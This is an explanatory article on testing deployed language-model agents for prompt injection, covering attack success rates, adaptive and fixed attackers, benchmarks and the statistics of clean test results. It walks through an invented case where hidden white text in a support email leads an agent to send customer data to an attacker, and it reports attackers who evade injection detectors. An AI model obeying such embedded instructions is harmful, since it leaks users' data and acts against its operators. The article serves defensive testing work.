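# Prompt injection testing schedules and AI security incident counts for deployed language-model systems

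## What prompt injection is and what the two measures report

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. It matters most for agents, which are language-model systems that can use tools to do things like send email or change records. Organisations that run such systems often report two measures related to prompt injection: the testing cadence, which is the rule for when they test a system, and the number of AI security incidents in some period.

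A hypothetical company has a customer-support agent that handles 1,000,000 sessions a month. Its annual risk report says, "Prompt injection: tested quarterly. AI security incidents: zero." Both claims may be true, but a reader would learn very little from them. "Tested quarterly" could mean that a specialist team spent two weeks each quarter attacking the agent through every channel it reads, or that someone pasted the same thirty well-known phrases into the chat window once a quarter. "Zero incidents" could mean that no attack succeeded or that nobody was monitoring for attacks. Before believing the report, a reader would need to know what the testers attacked, how hard they tried, how often they succeeded, what the company would have counted as an incident, and what share of incidents its monitoring would have detected.

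### How an injection works

When a customer opens a chat with the support agent, ordinary software assembles the model's input. The input starts with the operator's instructions (look up orders when asked, never discuss other customers), followed by the customer's message and anything the agent has retrieved, such as an order record or an old email. The software converts all of this into one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The model then computes likely next tokens one at a time until it has produced a reply or a request to use a tool.

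Developers do label the parts of the sequence and train models to give the operator's part priority. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that the right text can overcome. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. Language models have no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He says a model only predicts the next token and has no separate categories of "data" and "instructions", and that the usual defences try to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it.

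Indirect prompt injection exploits this through content the system reads, such as a web page, email or tool result. Suppose the invented company lets its agent search the support mailbox for earlier reports of a fault, look up customer records and send email. An attacker emails the mailbox a complaint about a popular kettle that will not switch off. Below the complaint, the attacker adds an instruction in white text on a white background to handle this fault by sending the customer's name, address and order history to the "recall desk", at an email address the attacker controls.

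A week later, a customer asks the agent about the same kettle. The agent searches the mailbox and adds the results, including the attacker's email, to the sequence. The model treats the hidden paragraph as an instruction and generates calls to the customer-record tool and then the email tool. The surrounding software runs both calls because the agent has permission to use both tools. The customer gets a good answer about her kettle, but the agent has also emailed her data to a stranger.

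Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the risk with an invented example that follows a standard pattern: a supposed vendor enquiry contains white text directing an agent to forward confidential emails. The attacker does not need to choose a victim. In its system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic points out that one payload in a public page or shared document can compromise any agent that processes it.

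In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a customer might type into the chat window that the agent's rules have changed and that it must now refund every order in full. The mechanism is the same as in indirect injection, but the hostile text arrives through the channel the company expects people to abuse, and the attack doesn't require an innocent customer in the session.

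Not everyone counts both direct and indirect injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which excludes direct injection. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers both, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against the Sol version, compared with an average of 3.77% in the indirect tests. The two sets of attacks differ, so the ratio between those numbers means little. Still, a company that reports testing for prompt injection but tests only its chat window may have missed the route where its agent is weaker.

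### Attempts, hijacks and the rates built on them

An attempt is one delivery of an injection to a system, whether or not it works. If the agent retrieves the kettle email in 40 sessions, that is 40 attempts. A hijack is an attempt in which the system acts on the attacker's instruction. If the model ignores the hidden paragraph, or mentions it to the customer and continues its task, the attempt is not a hijack. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "agent hijacking" more broadly, as another name for indirect prompt injection.

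The table shows one invented month at the company, as someone with perfect knowledge of every session would see it. Each attempt occurs in a different session.

| Term | Meaning | In the invented month |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Deliveries of an injection | 1,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions |
| Hijacks | Attempts after which the agent acted on the attacker's instruction | 20 |
| Attack success rate | Share of attempts that meet the success criterion, here a hijack | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
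| Sensitivity | Share of real hijacks that detection catches | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless sessions that detection wrongly flags | 999 of 999,000, or 0.1% |

Nobody at the company has this table. The staff see alerts, most of them false, and if they investigate well they find 12 hijacks. They do not see the other 8, so they cannot calculate their 60% sensitivity from live traffic alone. They cannot calculate the attack success rate that way either, because most failed attempts leave no noticeable trace. In practice, both rates come from tests, where the testers plant the injections and know how many there are.

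Attack success rates therefore depend on the testers' methods. A rate can be a share of attempts or a share of attacked tasks, and the two can differ widely for the same system. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 in coding environments with extended thinking and without extra safeguards, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, or about 45 out of 8,000, but succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. A company could report either figure, but the second matters more when an attacker can keep trying.

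The attacker's skill matters at least as much. OpenAI compared GPT-Red, a model it trained to find injections, with human red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. If OpenAI had used only the human testers, it would have measured a much lower attack success rate for the same model.

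### Vulnerabilities, test findings and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The support agent has one from the day the company connects it, because text from strangers enters the same sequence as the operator's instructions, and the system can both read customer records and send email. A test finding is a weakness that someone has demonstrated. For example, the company has a finding if a tester plants the kettle email in a copy of the system filled with fictitious customers and a fictitious address arrives at the tester's account. An incident is an actual event, such as a real customer's address reaching an outsider. Organisations and laws differ on how serious an event must be to count as an incident.

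Published cases are easy to misclassify. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's Atlas browser. A planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation instead. OpenAI's own automated attacker discovered this exploit, so it is a test finding, and no one lost a job because of it. EchoLeak is harder to classify. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite it as proof that the threat is real, since one email made Microsoft Copilot send files out. But its catalogue number, CVE-2025-32711, comes from a public register of vulnerabilities, and an entry there establishes that the weakness existed, not that a criminal used it against anyone.

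In the company's one-line report, "tested quarterly" means that the company looked for findings every quarter, and "zero incidents" means that it knows of no incidents. The report doesn't give the number of findings, so a company could hijack its own agent in every quarterly test, fix nothing, and still truthfully make the same report.

### Whether anyone can eliminate the weakness

In 2025 and 2026, the developers and national cyber agencies that addressed whether companies could remove the vulnerability outright gave little reason to expect it. If a company could, it could do so once, confirm the fix and stop worrying about either figure.

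David C considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. He calls the model an inherently confusable deputy, meaning a program with privileges that a less privileged party can trick it into using. He therefore advises owners to use ordinary, non-LLM safeguards to limit what the system can do, to distrust any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for another technology if they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. His argument is based on how current models work, so good test scores do not refute it, though a different kind of model might.

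Two weeks later, OpenAI reached a similar view as a developer, writing that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company added in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. The "recall desk" is an attack of that sort. It presents a false business procedure and contains no suspicious phrase for a filter to match.

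When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported that 1.4% of attacks still succeeded against its browser agent with improved safeguards. The attacker was adaptive, meaning it revised its attacks in response to how the target behaved, and it had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a meaningful risk and said that no browser agent is immune. Both companies sell these agents, so there is some reason to believe admissions that go against their commercial interest.

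The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends input validation and injection filters but says strong input controls only partly mitigate many common risks. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The invented company's agent, which can open any customer's record, would have trouble meeting that standard.

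The best evidence on the other side is a more recent browser test, in which Anthropic recorded no successful attack against Opus 5 running with its strongest safeguards across 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws about the strongest conclusion the result supports, while noting that the zero holds only with those safeguards on. Without them, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against the model with extended thinking. Attacks on another model, Claude Mythos 5, succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them, so most of the protection in that case came from software around the model. One layer inspects incoming content and another blocks dangerous tool calls. A company that builds its own agent on the same model cannot assume that it has either layer.

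The zero does not carry over to other settings. In the coding test, where the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and only the first of those layers was running, attacks still succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can optimise against the test scenarios and retry at will, while a real attacker usually cannot see the target and risks detection with each attempt. The defences have improved, and it is reasonable to expect lower success rates in the field than in these tests, but not zero.

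### Why a residual risk calls for both testing and detection

A company in this position can reduce the weakness but not eliminate it. Testing shows how much the company has reduced it, but only for the attacks the testers tried and the version they tested. A clean result in March is weaker evidence in April if the company has changed the model or given the agent a refund tool. Attacks also improve even when the system stays the same. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports, which is a large part of its case for continuous testing.

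But testing cannot show whether a real attacker got through last Tuesday. To detect that, the company needs records. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. In the kettle email attack, however, there are no failed calls to notice once the attacker has the wording right, because every tool call succeeds and is within the agent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same problem in a hypothetical procurement system, where an attacker acts through a trusted agent's identity and the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

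To measure its monitoring's sensitivity, the company needs known hijacks, which it can get from its own tests. For example, it can run 50 working injections through a copy of the system with the monitoring switched on and count the alerts. It can also turn attacks that the monitoring catches in live traffic into new test cases. OpenAI says it does this for Atlas, emulating in its own tests the techniques it sees outside attackers use.

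## Choosing what a test covers and what counts as passing

Before a company can report that it tests quarterly, it has to decide which systems to attack, which routes and what kind of attacker to use, and what result counts as a failure. These decisions can affect the result more than the defences do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured attack success rates as low as 1% against two defences, and above 95% against the same two when only the attacker changed.

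### Building the list of test cases

Testers first list the systems, then every channel through which untrusted text enters each one, then the harmful actions each system could take. Next, they pair channels with actions and choose the attackers. Finally, they set the success criterion before running any tests.

The invented company would start with its customer-support agent, but it should also list less visible uses of a language model, such as a tool that drafts replies for human staff. It would then list the channels that carry untrusted text, which is anything that someone outside the company could have written. For the support agent, these include the chat window, the support mailbox, email attachments, and the delivery note that customers type when they order. The delivery note is easy to miss because the agent reads it from the company's own database.

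The agent's tools and permissions are a better starting point for listing harmful actions than a list of famous attacks. An agent that can look up records, send email and change delivery addresses could send a customer's data to an outsider, redirect a parcel or, without using any tool, give a customer false instructions, such as a fraudulent address for a payment. Four channels and three actions make 12 pairs, and each pair becomes at least one test case.

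*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition whose 41 scenarios are a good template. Each scenario specified an ordinary user task, the place where the attacker's text would appear, the harmful action and the criteria for success. The organisers put injections only where an attacker could plausibly write, such as a review field or a code comment. They also included harmful actions close to the agent's normal work, which a company would overlook if it listed only spectacular thefts. In one scenario, the attack succeeded if an assistant sorting email marked a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it.

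The plan should also state what the attacker knows. The competition's attackers saw the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to trigger, more than most real attackers would know. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, though more skilled attackers could presumably have exceeded it. A company can reasonably give its testers the same information.

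### Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Suppose the company's testers send the kettle email, with its hidden instruction to send customer data to a false recall desk, to a copy of the system 200 times. The agent's reply repeats part of the hidden text in 50 sessions. In 16 sessions, the agent calls the email tool with the attacker's address. A rule in the surrounding software blocks 12 of those calls, so 4 emails arrive. The attack success rate is 25% if success means repeating hidden text, 8% if it means calling the email tool with the attacker's address, and 2% if it means the email arrives.

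Repeated text is the easiest to check, because a program can search for a phrase, but it is a poor measure for an agent. In some of the 50 sessions the agent may have been warning the customer about a suspicious email, and an agent can also obey an instruction without repeating it. The tool call is a sensible criterion for testing the model because it shows that the model followed the attacker. For the whole system, the criterion to use is the completed action, which shows that harm occurred. The company should record both, because only one rule protected the customers' data in the 12 blocked calls.

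Published results mix these criteria. Nasr and colleagues attacked one defence, StruQ, using the test it came with, in which the attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase, and succeeded in every case they tried. They attacked another, MetaSecAlign, using AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks where an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's task, and succeeded 96% of the time. These similar rates represent very different harms, and Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences.

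The competition had a stricter criterion for a successful attack. In most scenarios, the agent had to perform the harmful action and also hide it from the user. A program checked the tool calls, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 against criteria such as concealment, with a threshold of 7. This is too lenient for a company's pass mark, because a customer's data has leaked whether or not the agent admits it. Concealment is still worth recording, because customers can't report a harmful action that the agent has hidden from them.

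The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the competition made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. But they asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded. They presumably chose their more promising attempts, so neither percentage is the single correct rate. The published rates for 13 models, which range from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, count all attempts.

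A test also needs a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Nasr and colleagues found that automated classifiers can be unreliable judges, because text can fool a classifier just as it fools the model under test, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. For an agent, it is often simpler to inspect the test environment afterwards, for example to see whether an email reached the tester's account.

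The company should put all of this in a written plan before the test starts. If it chooses its criterion after seeing the results, it can report the 2% and leave out the 8%. The plan should also set the pass mark and the number of attempts, since a test with no successful injections is stronger evidence when more were attempted.

### Testing the model and the system around it

A test of the model alone shows what protection would remain if a filter failed or someone widened the agent's permissions. It also makes two candidate models easier to compare. But customers use the whole system, including its tools, permissions and filters, so the company needs to test that as well.

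*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why it is useful to test the model separately as well as the whole system. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defence configurations, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The configuration that did not fail used an output filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. A test of the model alone would have missed this protection, but testing only the whole system would have hidden how little the model contributed.

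Copying that filter would not be enough for the invented company, because its agent can leak an address through the email tool, and a filter that checks only replies to customers would miss the email. The test copy therefore needs the same tools, permissions and filters as the live system.

Testing the parts of a system separately and multiplying their failure rates can understate how often attacks succeed. If 10% of attacks fool the model and a detector misses 10% of known attacks, the combined rate is 1% only if the attacks that fool the model are no better than the others at evading the detector. A competent attacker looks for text that does both. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors they tested and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

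### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The test that takes the least effort is a fixed payload suite, a saved list of injections that testers deliver unchanged. In several studies comparing such lists with adaptive attackers, the lists consistently made defences look better than they are.

The gap between the success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks varies a good deal. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful attack of each kind against each of several defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, summarised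 in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), found that adaptive attacks beat all eight defences it examined, with success rates above 50%.

Nasr and colleagues report the largest gap. They attacked 12 defences, some of them designed against jailbreaks (attempts by users to obtain forbidden content) rather than prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The attackers had ample computing power and, in some tests, knowledge of the defence. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its tool calls, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew the design. These are worst-case figures, but a company that wants to know whether a defence works should give its testers the design too.

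On a subset of scenarios, more than 500 human participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. In OpenAI's later comparison, GPT-Red found far more successful attacks than the company's human red-teamers. The two comparisons involved different people, tools and amounts of effort, so there is no general answer to whether human or automated attackers are stronger.

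A fixed suite is still useful alongside an adaptive attacker. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, calls a low success rate for fixed attacks "cheaply earned", and its attacker regained some success against most defences that had suppressed those attacks. But in a few cases, mainly against weak defences, its success rate was lower than the fixed attack's. The benchmark requires every new injection to differ from the original ones, so its attacker could not reuse injections that had already worked.

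An automated attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the target. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, describes running the automated attacker PISmith against its models. In most configurations no attack succeeded, so PISmith had no signal from which to improve. *RAISED* states that a failed optimisation run is not evidence of robustness. Testers can guard against this problem by first running the attacker against a deliberately weakened copy of the system. If the attacker can't hijack the copy, its failure to hijack the real system is very weak evidence that the system is robust.

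### Counting techniques rather than payloads

Test reports often give the number of attacks, but an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026) casts doubt on whether a large number means a thorough test. The underlying paper, by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *PIPETTE*, concerns using discovered attacks to train a more resistant model.

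The researchers ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and compromised 68.75% of the pairs at least once, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 and compromised 33.39%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested both copies on 40 task pairs from a different benchmark, AgentDojo, using one fixed attack and two adaptive attackers with about 250 attempts per pair. In each copy's worst result of the three, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 pairs and the other copy in 11.

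He and colleagues attribute the gap partly to repetition. Once an automated attacker finds a technique that works, rewording that technique can earn more reward than looking for another. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by wording. To measure variety in technique, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring components. They scored from 0 to 1 how well those components explained attacks the tools had never produced. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early stage.

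The PIPETTE system's attacker earns extra reward for a working attack that the known components do not explain. It scored about 0.60 and found 8,299 working attacks, more than either rival. When a copy was trained on these attacks with the same method, attacks succeeded against it in only 8 of the 40 tasks. The largest collection produced the best defence but the second largest produced the worst, so the number of attacks alone was a poor guide to the quality of the defence.

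The experiment is small, with 40 tasks worth 2.5 percentage points each. The researchers chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe a stress test, not typical use. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. PISmith's collection gave the worse defence in three of the four combinations, but in two of those the difference was one or two tasks, and in the fourth PISmith's was better by one task. The evidence that a larger collection can be much worse therefore comes mostly from the 19-to-11 result. He and colleagues don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause. The collections also differed in size and sampling, and nobody has compared the coverage model's scores with human judgement.

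If 1,000 payloads all use one technique, an agent that recognises it will pass all 1,000, and the company will have learned about only one weakness. It would learn more from twenty payloads that use ten techniques. The company should label each payload by technique and report the results for each technique. Two testers may categorise techniques differently, so the report should list the techniques as well as count them.

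PIPETTE's own low attack success rates also depend on the attackers. Its two adaptive attackers used a small model with 4 billion parameters and had no instructions specific to the defence. The stronger one succeeded in 37 of 40 tasks against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and in 4 after PIPETTE's training. That drop is convincing because the attacker clearly works on that model. Against the undefended Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded in only 7 tasks, so a fall to 1 shows less. The same attacker hijacked a Llama-3.1-8B agent with Meta-SecAlign in 5 of 40 tasks, or 12.5%, while Nasr and colleagues reported 96% against that defence. The tasks and attackers differed, and the underlying models may have too, but anyone who saw only the 12.5% would overestimate Meta-SecAlign's security.

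### Matching the type of test to its purpose

Much of the appeal of fixed suites is that they require less computation and human effort. He and colleagues ran each fixed attack once on 420 AgentDojo task pairs. Running both adaptive attackers on the same pairs would have taken up to 209,160 runs for each defence, so they used only 40 pairs for those attackers. Testing with people takes time and money. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe lasted three weeks, had a prize pool of $40,000 and drew 464 participants. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for each valid weakness they report, costs less when nobody finds anything, but then the company cannot tell whether anyone looked.

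| Type of test | What it finds best | Cost | Repeatability | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payload suite | Known attacks that work again after a change | Low: one run per payload and task | High | Every release |
| Automated adaptive attacker | New wording and combinations that suit this system | Hundreds of runs per task | Moderate: same tool and budget, different attacks | Short run at major releases, full run in a deep test |
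| Human red team | Plausible business stories and routes missing from the list | Days or weeks of skilled work | Low | Periodic deep test |
| Bug bounty | Weaknesses in the live product that insiders overlooked | Payments, plus staff time to check reports | Very low | Between deep tests |

A release check has to be quick and the same each time, so that a worse result can be attributed to the release rather than to a more skilled tester. A fixed suite meets both needs. A periodic deep test is meant to find what the suite misses, so the adaptive attacker and the human team should cover every channel-action pair and be free to go beyond the list.

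Participants in competitions and bounties choose their own targets, so coverage is uneven. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. A company that relies on a bounty may get twenty reports about its chat window and none about delivery notes. For a single model release, Anthropic has combined external red-teaming, a live bug bounty, and adaptive attackers for coding, computer use and browser use.

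Attacks found in the expensive tests should be added to the cheap one. Dziemian and colleagues built a reusable set of 2,679 attacks from their competition, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. Someone else's suite may be less useful, because attacks that work on one model can fail on another. They published 95 attacks that had worked against Qwen, but none transferred to any closed model in the competition. A company whose agent runs on one of those closed models would probably pass all 95 and learn almost nothing. Suites also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

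### Reading developers' published results

Developers now publish prompt injection results for many of their models, and a company choosing a model will want to use them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of its own and rival models on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat covers the Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in October. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan has also launched a public tracker.

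| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% in 1 attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% in 1 attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% in 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
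| Muse Spark | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark as Opus 5 | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's own tests | 0.01% direct, 2.87% indirect (from robustness scores of 99.99% and 97.13%) | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 2.3% within 15 | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 94.3% within 15 | iAfrica |

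Models can be compared only on results from the same test. The table's figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 come from different benchmarks, whose attacks may differ in strength, so they don't show that Opus 5 is 20 times as robust. Results also depend on the setting, as they did for Opus 5. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without any safeguards, but attacks succeeded most of the time when it operated a graphical interface.

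Who ran the test also matters. Anthropic published the comparison in which its model came first, although its models are close behind two Gemini models on Gray Swan's tracker. Vendors of security products have their own reasons to find weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of simulated business workflows, claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model, so the claim is at best out of date.

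A model that resists prompt injection well may still be open to other kinds of abuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test reported. But in coding and computer-use settings without the extra production safeguards, it had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models evaluated. The invented company lets anyone type into its chat window, so it should look at both results. These tests can help it choose a model, but they didn't use its mailbox, tools or permissions, so it still needs to test its own agent.

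### Checking that the system still does its job

An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of 0% but would be useless to customers, so every security test needs a companion test with harmless tasks.

He and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without injections. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of them, but only 15.46% after the researchers trained it to imitate safe responses to RL-Hammer's attacks. Attackers hijacked the trained version in 6 of the 40 hard tasks, one of the lower figures in the comparison of RL-Hammer and PISmith, so reporting only the security result would have made the training look successful.

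Testing only on clean tasks, which contain no injections, can miss how much a defense interferes with the user's task during an attack. PromptGuard is a filter that discards any content it flags as an injection. It seemed to do no harm on clean tasks, where Qwen3-4B completed 63.92% with the filter and 61.86% without it. Under one fixed attack, the attacker succeeded in only 0.24% of cases, but the agent completed the user's task in only 16.19% because the filter had discarded information it needed. With PIPETTE's training and no filter, the attacker succeeded in 1.43% of cases and the agent completed the user's task in 58.10%.

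For the support agent, this means testing ordinary requests both in clean sessions and in sessions where the agent retrieves the kettle email. If a filter discards the whole set of search results, the customer gets no answer about her kettle. An attacker who can't steal anything could still disrupt support by sending hostile emails about every popular product. The harmless set should also include text that looks like an instruction, such as a customer's note to ignore her previous email and deliver the parcel to her office.

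Security and usefulness also need a joint score for each session, because an agent can finish the customer's task and the attacker's in the same session. He and colleagues use a simple one in training:

score = U × (1 − A)

A session scores 1 only if the agent completes the user's task and doesn't complete the attacker's. On Qwen3.6-27B under the stronger adaptive attacker, an agent with a rival defence called SecOPD completed 37 of 40 user tasks, and PIPETTE's completed 36. But the attacker succeeded in 12 tasks against SecOPD and 2 against PIPETTE, so SecOPD's agent met both conditions in at most 28 tasks and PIPETTE's in at least 34.

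The invented company could therefore release a new version only if no test case ends with customer data leaving the system or a delivery address changing. The rule could also require that the share of sessions that score 1 not drop by more than two percentage points from the previous version, whether or not an injection is present.

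## How many attempts a clean test result needs

Ten thousand attempts with no hijacks are much stronger evidence than ten, though either would satisfy the security part of the invented company's release rule. Simple statistics show how much stronger, provided the attempts differ enough from each other and resemble what real attackers would do.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt independently has the same probability p of hijacking the agent. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, 300 attempts would all fail about 4.9% of the time, so a clean result would be surprising. It would be even less likely if p were higher.

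By convention, testers rule out every rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the 95% upper limit, which solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If none of n attempts succeed, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at about 3/n. For 0 of 300 attempts, that limit is about 1%, though the true rate could be far lower. Limits calculated this way will be too low at most one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%, because that probability would depend on what the company had reason to believe before the test. A single success raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 1 of 300.

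A reported rate of 0% means little without the number of attempts. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, its true rate could still have been as high as about 0.11%. In the paper's own example, 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failures either before or after safety training, so it was impossible to tell from the counts whether the training had helped.

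The rule of three also holds only if the testers notice every success. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. The rule would give a limit of about 0.0004%, but they used a threshold of 0.0029%, nearly seven times higher. They assumed their audit would reliably recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. For the invented company, a judge that misses one hijack in five would raise the limit after 300 clean attempts from 1% to 1.25%.

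### Attackers who keep trying

A success rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can send more than one email. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1% and k = 100, the probability is about 63%. The table combines this formula with the rule of three to show how little protection some clean results guarantee.

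| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper limit per attempt | Chance of a hijack within 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The chance of at least one hijack differs from the expected number of hijacks, which is k × p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates the two in a footnote about a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. For the invented company, 1,000 attempts a month at a 1% success rate would mean about 10 hijacks a month.

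Real attempts rarely meet the formula's conditions. On the earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. At that rate, the formula gives 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that some attacks or scenarios are much harder than others. If half of a company's scenarios had a 2% success rate and the other half could never be attacked successfully, the average would be 1%, but an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed in only 43% of scenarios.

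However, the formula can underestimate the chance of success when an attacker learns from failed attempts. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance on each of the first 50 attempts and, having learned from the failures, a 5% chance on each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success is then about 95%, compared with the 63% that the formula gives for a constant 1%. Because the formula's estimate can be too high or too low, a company that wants to know what a persistent attacker could do should measure it. It can give an adaptive attacker 100 attempts at each scenario and report the share of scenarios in which the attacker has succeeded after 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

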